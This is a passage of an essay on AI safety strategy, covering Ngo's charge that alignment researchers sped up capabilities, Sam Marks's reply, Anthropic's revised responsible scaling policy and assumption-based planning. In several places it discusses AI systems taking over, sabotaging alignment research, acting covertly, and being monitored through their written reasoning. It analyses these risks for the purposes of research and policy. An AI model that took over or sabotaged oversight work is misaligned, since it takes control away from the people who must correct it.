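The first step of the argument is open to doubt because different parts of the field had different aims. Ngo concedes that the aim of advancing alignment faster than capabilities doesn't seem to have guided MIRI much. In 2015, for example, Nate Soares said MIRI's research was guided by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the problem were far simpler. Ngo thinks the aim of outpacing capabilities began as a background consideration and became important later, when effective altruists, who try to work out which actions do the most good, joined the field and began to justify research by its expected consequences.

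Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer and early critic of MIRI's strategy, says that for years MIRI planned to build a self-improving "friendly" AI itself, with a small team that might include only one philosopher. He bases this on a plan that MIRI stated around 2013 and did not clearly retract until much later, and on what a former employee told him. Ngo replied that the plan would at least have failed gracefully, because it called for understanding agents in theory before building anything powerful.

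If Wei Dai is right, the people who went to build AI at OpenAI and Anthropic were not abandoning the field's original aim, since its founders had also meant to build AI. More broadly, he concludes that people are generally bad at strategy, so the field's mistakes don't need a special explanation in terms of power or prestige. That is hard to refute, but it doesn't explain why so many of the mistakes sped up AI.

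The aim is also hard to attribute to the most important individuals. Ngo notes that Amodei wrote little in public about his early views on alignment, and complains that he never publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic should not advance capabilities. It is much harder to hold someone to a private intention. One commenter thought the people Ngo criticises had never considered acceleration forbidden, but saw it as a drawback that benefits could outweigh. Another, whom Ngo addresses as Tom, answered that anyone who first promised to favour alignment and later said that putting the right people in power would make up for the damage should lose some credibility. Whether a particular researcher did that depends on what he or she said at the start.

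### Easier work and better rewards

One commenter proposed a simpler explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially when AI systems were weak. The commenter added that drawing attention to the importance of human-level AI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, a sincere community could have ended up with the same record, and it isn't clear that a better route was available.

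This explains the results better than it explains the decision to carry on. Someone who wanted alignment to advance faster, and saw that the work mainly helped capabilities, could have stopped or kept the results private, as some people did. Ngo cites MIRI, which made its research private by default, and an independent researcher known as Janus. More than a year before step-by-step prompting became common, Janus knew that it made models perform better, and by Ngo's account she chose not to publicise it widely.

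Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described how such restraint hurt his group. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed how language models were limited by having nowhere to write out their working, and how to build software around them that would make them better agents. The group judged these to be easy ways to advance capabilities, so it wrote nothing about them and continued its theoretical work. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," Kulveit wrote. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money until its funding improved in 2026.

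He sees the same problem in the reputation of Daniel Kokotajlo, whom people admire for the way he left OpenAI. If Kokotajlo had been more far-sighted, he might never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him. Others replied that working at an AI company damages a person's reputation in their circles, so the rewards probably vary across the field.

Kulveit thinks people's beliefs drift until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful. He doesn't think they consciously trade human survival for money. This drift would make the fourth step of Ngo's argument true without anybody lying, since a researcher could choose a project mainly for its prestige while sincerely believing that it served alignment. Ngo reports something like this about himself. He says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also once voted against a forum post that criticized the field's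 relationship with the company, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating it.

Kulveit and Ngo disagree more about the remedy. Kulveit wants to change the incentives, because most people can't keep making sacrifices. Ngo is content with a smaller group who can.

Ngo can find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there, and also counts this against him. But an employee's silence is poor evidence of what they believed. For example, someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy department in 2018 recalled that the company guided researchers to answer questions about existential risk by dismissing such talk as science-fiction alarmism. It took months of internal pressure to relax this rule.

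### Marks's reply

Sam Marks leads a team at Anthropic that he calls scalable oversight. *Sam Marks*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, calls it Cognitive Oversight. Marks restated Ngo's argument as it applied to himself: he follows a policy like Christiano and Leike's, their policy made things worse, and so he should change his. He agreed that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place and that he should drop the policy if it had turned out badly, and he said he would not argue that this time would be different. He disputes only the claim that Christiano and Leike's policy made things worse.

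Marks accepts many of Ngo's examples of acceleration. He thinks some of it was unavoidable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and fixing them makes the products more valuable. He weighs the harm against several ways in which the present could be worse. Today's systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor, and they are somewhat useful for work that is hard to check. He thinks building AI from language models probably helped with all of these.

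His own plan is to develop AI in successive generations, with each one helping to make the next safe. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a study of whether language models can help with alignment research, though one commenter thought Anthropic's published version covered much simpler tasks than Marks has in mind. For his plan to work, every generation has to meet two conditions:

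- It does not successfully take over.
- It is useful enough in making sure that the next generation also meets both conditions. To be useful, it must be capable of the work and must not sabotage it.

Small improvements matter a lot in a plan like this. As an illustration, if each generation has a 95% chance of meeting the conditions given that the last one did, the chance that ten in a row meet them is about 60%. At 97% per generation, it is about 74%. Marks believes that past safety work has made several such improvements.

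Ngo's main objection is that nobody can measure how close an AI system is to taking over, so a company can believe the plan is working until it fails. He would instead ask whether each generation of AI systems gains more power for itself than people gain by using it. He compares the developers to a British governor of India, who is outnumbered and stays in control only while the population is divided, but copies of one model with a strong shared character might cooperate easily. His test would give an earlier warning than waiting for a takeover, although he admits that it is hard to define control.

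Ngo also attributes most of the good news to luck, and Marks agrees that luck played a large part. Another commenter doubted that commercially useful safety work adds much, because companies already have reasons to fix faults that customers notice. If companies would fix these faults anyway, fixing them sooner gives nobody more time for the harder problems. The reply was that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix long before it is obvious enough to make the world stop and wait for a solution.

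### What would have happened otherwise

The argument that someone else would have done it relies on a counterfactual, and it is especially unreliable when that someone else is making the same argument. Ngo stresses that alignment researchers were deeply involved in all three ChatGPT-like systems that companies developed in 2022.

Suppose the three teams would have launched popular chatbots in November 2022, January 2023 and March 2023, and a company with no alignment researchers would have launched one in January 2025. Only the first date is real. If the first team had held back, the public would have waited two months longer. If either of the other teams had held back, the wait would not have changed. Each team can truthfully say it made little difference, but together they brought the first popular chatbot forward by 26 months.

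Ngo is judging a community, so the joint figure is the relevant one for him, but it depends entirely on the guess about the outsider. One commenter argued that Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory and many academics would have carried on without help from people worried about AI risk. Ngo partly agrees, since he thinks Hao is wrong to claim that large language models could only have come from OpenAI. The same commenter added that without safety-minded people in the companies, no chief executives would have warned the public about extinction, and campaigners would have looked like complete outsiders when they met politicians.

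Funders face the same difficulty. By Ngo's account, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which was 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged. Press reports later put the donations OpenAI actually received at $133 million, so the grant was more than a fifth of the total. A funder who reasoned that 3% would hardly matter would have been wrong about the share, but the grant may still have had little effect.

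The verdict also depends on what the community's record is compared with. Commenters on both sides thought it implausible that the community had made AI less aligned, at a given level of capability, than it would have been if the community had never existed. Tom made a narrower claim, that today's systems would be better aligned if everyone in AI safety had refused to do capabilities work. The most serious charge the evidence could support is therefore that the community did worse than it could have. Ngo doesn't try to prove even this by adding up harms and benefits, because he thinks people can't evaluate such alternatives reliably. That is a fair reason for caution, but it applies equally to anyone who wants to show net harm.

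### Evidence that could settle more of it

Some of the disputed alternatives could be tested experimentally. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue, without human feedback. In reply, Ngo cites OpenAI's report that its raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. That result bears on Christiano's claim only if OpenAI had also trained the larger model on good examples, a detail Ngo added to the sentence he quotes. Another researcher objected that InstructGPT had probably learned to please those particular raters. A direct test would be to train the same underlying model with and without human feedback and compare which version ordinary users keep using.

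Motives are harder to test, and the best evidence would be documents written before anyone knew how things would turn out. Court papers from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman already include a journal that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman kept in 2017. Ngo mentions a long, unreleased document from around 2018 in which Amodei argued for scaling. Ngo's case would be weaker if such documents showed researchers weighing projects' effects on alignment against their effects on capabilities and dropping those that failed the comparison, and much stronger if they showed researchers choosing projects first and looking for a safety argument afterwards.

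Marks proposes judging current work by whether he would be glad for every AI developer to read it, which someone who mainly wanted Anthropic to win would not be. He publishes less than he used to, and says this may be a bad sign. Some of the unpublished work is just dull, some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, and some would make models more commercially valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues to release it. Counting how much work his team withholds for each reason would be informative even if the work stayed private.

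Restraint leaves the least evidence, since anyone can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept quiet. One commenter suggested that researchers publish a hash of each such idea, a short code computed from the text that reveals nothing about it but can later prove that the text existed. They could release the text once somebody else had made the same discovery. Another commenter had considered this but decided against it, because proving that an idea was any good takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, which is a lot of effort for an idea one has decided not to pursue.

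## What can go wrong when a plan stays unexamined

Ngo and his critics disagree about whether alignment researchers meant what they said, but even a field of sincere researchers can go wrong by relying on a plan that nobody has examined. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many organisations' unwelcome surprises to assumptions that their leaders did not expect to fail or had forgotten they were making. The assumptions of an implicit plan are even easier to miss because nobody wrote them down.

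The plan that some safety researchers followed in 2024 illustrates most of the dangers. They expected AI companies' voluntary promises to pause, called responsible scaling policies, to allow time for AI-assisted alignment research. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and its staff have since explained in detail what went wrong with it.

### Steps that everyone leaves to someone else

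A step can go undone even if everyone agrees that it matters. Suppose 20 teams could each take up a neglected problem, and each team thinks each of the others has a 10% chance of doing so. Each team calculates an 86% chance that at least one of the other 19 will work on it, and sensibly chooses something else. But if every team reasons this way, the true chance may be close to zero. Kovařík's hope that somebody else will deal with a sharp left turn carries this risk if most of his colleagues share it.

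Something similar happened between companies and governments. Anthropic (2026) says it had expected to be unable to implement the safeguards for its most capable future models alone. For example, it might have to protect a model from theft by the most capable state hackers. RAND considers this impossible at present and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic hoped that governments would help once the dangers became clear.

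Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a statement of his own views, that he found governments much more willing to require what AI companies already do than what no company does yet. The company was therefore waiting for governments to make the hardest safeguards possible, while governments were waiting for companies to show that safeguards were practical, and both had good reason to wait.

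### Assumptions that nobody checks

People can stop noticing an assumption because it has been true for a long time. During the Cold War, American national security planners usually extended current trends into one most likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, consider this reasonable for a stable world. When the Soviet empire collapsed, organisations had to modify or replace their plans without knowing what the new era would be like. Planners could hardly have predicted the date of the collapse, but they could have asked which parts of their plans would be useless without a Soviet threat.

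The 2024 plan assumed that tests would show clearly when a model had become dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would not help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

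This was a serious problem because the plan depended on test results that would alarm governments in time. Karnofsky had noticed the weakness and had been pushing for a new policy for about a year. But someone outside the company who joined an evaluations team in 2025 to make the promises work would have had to discover the weakness on their own.

### Copied work and changing reasons

When a group does something for a good reason, others can copy the activity without the reason. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's by early 2026. For the 2024 plan, the important part of a framework was the promise to stop. But *Have we already lost?* reports that many of the policies never mention ending the deployment of a model, and that even the next best, from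 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, set much looser conditions for continuing. An observer who only counted frameworks would have missed this reason to worry and thought the plan was going well.

Reasons can also change while the work stays the same, as Ngo says they did in the alignment community. Responsible scaling policies are a good test case, because two people who seem to have helped propose them now describe their purpose differently. In the original proposal, as quoted in *Have we already lost?*, dangerous capabilities were expected to lead to a halt. Karnofsky, who developed the idea with the evaluation organisation METR, says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out practices that could later become law, and build agreement about the risks.

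The evidence is mixed on whether Karnofsky changed the goal when pausing became inconvenient. METR's introduction to the idea already allowed a developer to continue if less careful rivals were rushing ahead, provided the developer admitted that continuing was no longer safe. But Anthropic originally wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it would pause alone.

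People most likely supported the same promise for different reasons and never had to compare them. The immediate work was to write policies and build tests, whether the aim was to stop dangerous development or to improve safeguards. The difference mattered only when the company began to seriously consider thresholds that might force it to stop.

### Failure without a standard for success

If nobody says what would count as success, a step can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's ASL-3 rules included a security standard, and Karnofsky describes confusion about what it required. Some people thought the company was trying to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing its models, while others thought the target was lower. He considers the first goal unrealistic in the time available, and thinks the company would probably have met the second even without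 one of its main new measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Depending on which goal was intended, the same security work either failed or probably did more than the standard required.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. The company's reason was that the relevant dangers came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of theft. That may well be right, but because the company clarified the target so late, outsiders can't easily tell whether it met the original target or moved it.

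### What became of the 2024 plan

The second part of *Have we already lost?*, written in early 2026, finds that most of the plan's ways of buying time had failed or weakened. Other companies' promises were looser than Anthropic's, xAI had plausibly already broken its own, and Anthropic had relaxed the policy that the others copied. AI was also improving so quickly that the author could not rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. This pace made each month of delay more valuable and left less time to arrange it.

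The more ambitious technical research had mostly not succeeded either. The author's examples are mechanistic interpretability, the theoretical work of the research group ARC, and attempts to build AI scientists that do not act as agents. This lack of success made help from AI more important to the plan. Concentrating talent at Anthropic was not clearly bad, since a plan to win the race needs a strong company, but it meant that any mistake the company made about safety would affect much of the community.

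American politics made things worse. After the November 2024 election, the author felt that AI governance had moved to "hard mode", and the new administration went on to oppose or revoke many of the measures that had seemed promising. One reader objected to the author's insults about the administration, arguing that a national problem is very hard to solve if half the voters think you hate them. The risk of a change of government was easy to foresee, since anyone making the plan in mid-2024 knew when the election would be.

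The third part gives reasons for optimism. In 2024, many people doubted that Anthropic could keep up with rivals that had more computing power. By 2026, its best models were competitive with OpenAI's. This made the plan's less popular alternative look more plausible, which was to win by a large enough margin to use the lead for safety work. Most government AI safety institutes and company safety teams had survived. The American public remained sceptical of AI, but mainly because of electricity use and jobs, and one reader warned that policies popular for those reasons might do little to prevent extinction.

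The author also thought that European governments had become more willing to defy the United States, so more countries might act if they became convinced of the danger. A reader asked how a European leader could slow down Anthropic, then suggested that the Netherlands could withhold the equipment Taiwan uses to make chips.

The most important good news was that makeshift alignment methods still worked. Models were poor at acting covertly without much prompting, their written reasoning was still honest enough to be useful for monitoring, and nobody had seen them deliberately sabotage work inside the companies. The author concluded that the community had not already lost, but accepted that these methods might stop working on future systems.

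### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Under the old policy's "if–then" rules, once a model passed a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards in place or stop. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer includes a general promise to pause when safeguards are inadequate.

Anthropic's main argument is that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is good if Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the outcome much safer, but the company has an obvious interest in believing that it does.

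Karnofsky gives another argument, which is less convenient for Anthropic. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging, because the company would then have had to pause or slow down. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't believe staff made unreasonable judgements, but rules like these will tend to make risk assessments dishonest.

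The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, and publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, but they came to think that admitting the constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They worried, though, that other companies would weaken their promises without becoming more open in return. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

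Some of Anthropic's promises to delay "highly capable" models remain. It provisionally defines these as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has a clear lead and can't yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse.

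The second condition would work badly if all companies adopted it. Suppose three companies will soon have such models. If each has strong evidence that the other two are careful, all three must be careful. But if one is reckless, or merely secretive, the promise no longer requires the other two to be careful. The promise could preserve a high standard once the industry had reached it, but would do little to help the industry reach it.

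Anthropic judged that its old policy had partly succeeded. The policy had led to better safeguards against misuse, similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and laws in California, New York and the European Union that require such frameworks, but it had not created much agreement about the risks. These results are better by Karnofsky's standard than by that of the 2024 plan, which needed the promises to gain time.

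The new policy is also easy to revise. Anthropic lists three further versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026.

### What a pause by one company would achieve

Karnofsky does not expect any leading AI company to slow down significantly on its own because of this kind of policy. Some companies are not far behind the leaders, and he thinks they would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also thinks a pause would probably look like crying wolf while the evidence of danger remains unclear. He accepts that pausing alone might one day be the best way to raise the alarm, but he does not want Anthropic to commit to that in advance.

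Williams and Freund put more weight on the signal a pause would have sent. They think it would have shown credibly that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have moved others to deal with the problem of competition. A published report that finds the risk unacceptable but defends the release anyway will not have the same effect. However, they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

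Both arguments are about how a pause would affect other companies and governments. The 2024 plan also needed a pause to provide research time, and a company could gain some of that time even if nobody else reacted. But it would have to use the time for alignment, and its rivals could use the same weeks to catch up, leaving it a smaller lead to use for safety later.

### Assumption-based planning

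Dewar and colleagues developed a method for finding the weak assumptions in a plan while helping the US Army to plan up to 30 years ahead. It is mainly a way to improve an existing plan, and has five steps:

1. Identify the important assumptions, which a later book on the method, Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls "load-bearing". An assumption here is an assertion about the future that underlies the plan.
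2. Find the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could overturn within the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts, events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which are meant to prevent an assumption from failing or, if its failure would be welcome, to cause it.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for the failure. The planners do this by imagining a world in which the assumption has already failed and asking what they would wish they had done.

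The table applies the method to the 2024 plan for the period from mid-2024 to the end of 2028. All five assumptions are vulnerable.

| Load-bearing assumption | Warning sign | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can halt AI development soon | Most legislators back a halt | Campaign to make the assumption fail | Design a treaty and inspections in advance |
| Companies will keep their promises to pause | A company adds exceptions to its promise | Press for laws that bind every developer | List research worth doing in a pause of a few weeks |
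| Tests will show when a model is dangerous | Models pass quick tests, but longer studies stay inconclusive | Pay for faster and more decisive tests | Agree beforehand how to treat an unclear result |
| AI can help with alignment before it becomes too dangerous | A model sabotages a research task in a trial | Improve methods of controlling AI systems | Keep some teams that can work without AI |
| People can specify the problems well enough for AI | Reviewers miss errors planted in AI-written research | Try out specifications on current models | Fund people to work on the vaguer problems |

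*Have we already lost?* states versions of every assumption except the third, which follows from its description of the promises. The judgements that the assumptions are vulnerable, and the entries in the other three columns, are illustrations made with the benefit of hindsight. Neither RAND nor the plan's supporters proposed them.

The plan also assumed that researchers could not solve the alignment problem without AI. The plan would have changed if this were false, but the disappointing results of ambitious research suggest that the assumption was not very likely to be wrong. There is therefore no need to watch for signs that it is failing.

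Two of the signs in the table have appeared. One was the inconclusive testing for biological risks. The other, a broadened exception, came even earlier. Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that the second version extended this exception to cover a rival about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That version took effect in October 2024, 16 months before Anthropic dropped the pledge. Someone watching for exceptions could have concluded that the company would probably not pause alone, and started work on the hedge.

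It is less certain that anyone would have acted on the sign. Dewar and colleagues find the method more effective near the top of an organisation, and no one is in charge of the alignment field. A particular person would have to watch each warning sign, and a funder would have to be willing to respond. Dewar and colleagues also admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, since planners may enjoy a method that doesn't improve their plans.

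### The case against an agreed plan

The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended a different approach in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). He argued that officials facing a complicated problem cannot list all their goals and compare every option. They do better to consider a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, and correct it if it works poorly. People who disagree about goals can often agree on the next step, and when one group neglects something important, another group that cares about it is likely to object.

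Much of this fits alignment research, where people disagree about how much risk is acceptable but can agree that a particular test is worth running. Polanyi's account of scientists adjusting to one another's work leads to a similar conclusion. A reader of Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* also doubted that a single coherent safety plan would be desirable, because the problem is so complex and uncertain.

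Trying varied approaches can protect a field even if each is fairly weak. Suppose three groups try independent approaches, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%, so the field should not give them up for an agreed plan with a 50% chance. But the approaches may share an assumption. Suppose all three work only if companies provide enough time, which has a 50% chance of happening, and each then has an independent 60% chance of success. Each approach still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 47%. The groups can benefit from finding out what they have in common while keeping their separate approaches.

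Organisations may also have good reasons not to publish every step. Rob, a colleague who wrote up Yudkowsky and Soares's challenge to the AI companies, mentions two. A short public account can make a good but strange idea sound foolish, so people dismiss it when they later hear the full argument. Publishing a plan that depends on a theory of how to build very capable AI could also reveal that theory. He would accept a plan with vague passages if it were still much more concrete than a promise to be careful later. Examining the plan privately avoids both problems, but outsiders then can't point out what the organisation has missed.

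Publishing a plan can also make it hard to change, and Karnofsky's experience with Anthropic's first policy is good evidence of this. He thought of the policy as a draft, and was frustrated when people came to treat it as a "sacred cow" and any loosening as dishonourable. If he had expected this, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version. Some of the resistance was reasonable, though, since a promise is worth little if a company can drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

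*Patterns in Strategy Formation* describes bureaucratic momentum, drawing partly on American policy in Vietnam. Declaring a strategy could add to this momentum, because officials who have defended it in public may find it harder to abandon. But an unspoken strategy can have momentum too, and can continue for years because nobody has noticed that there is a decision to make.

### When examination is worth the trouble

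Anthropic's experience suggests that writing down what a plan depends on can be useful even when a rigid promise about how to respond is harmful. When the company introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky helped write a report on why it believed they met the standard. He found that collecting the information in one place showed the biggest weaknesses and which parts of the argument mattered most. Later, when someone proposed a change to the safeguards, people often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update, which discouraged careless changes without forbidding good ones. This account comes from someone who worked on the report, but it is hard to see why he would invent it while criticising other parts of the same policy.

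Lindblom's small steps work best when people discover mistakes quickly and can reverse them. They are much less safe when a step is hard or impossible to reverse, and alignment research includes some such steps. A researcher can drop a disappointing experiment in a week, but a community that has sent most of its best people to one company can't easily rebuild the organisations they left. If an AI system takes over, people may be unable to correct anything.

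Examining a plan matters more when feedback is slow. A team that spends five years preparing a problem for future AI systems will not learn until the end whether those systems can solve it, so it should decide early which intermediate results would make it stop. Examination also matters more when groups share assumptions. The field is usually protected from one group's mistake because other groups are doing something else, but if most of the field relies on the same promise or test, its failure affects nearly everyone at once.

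Many research decisions have none of these features. A student choosing between two short experiments on a small model can try one and switch if it fails, and would probably learn more from the first result than from a week of listing assumptions.
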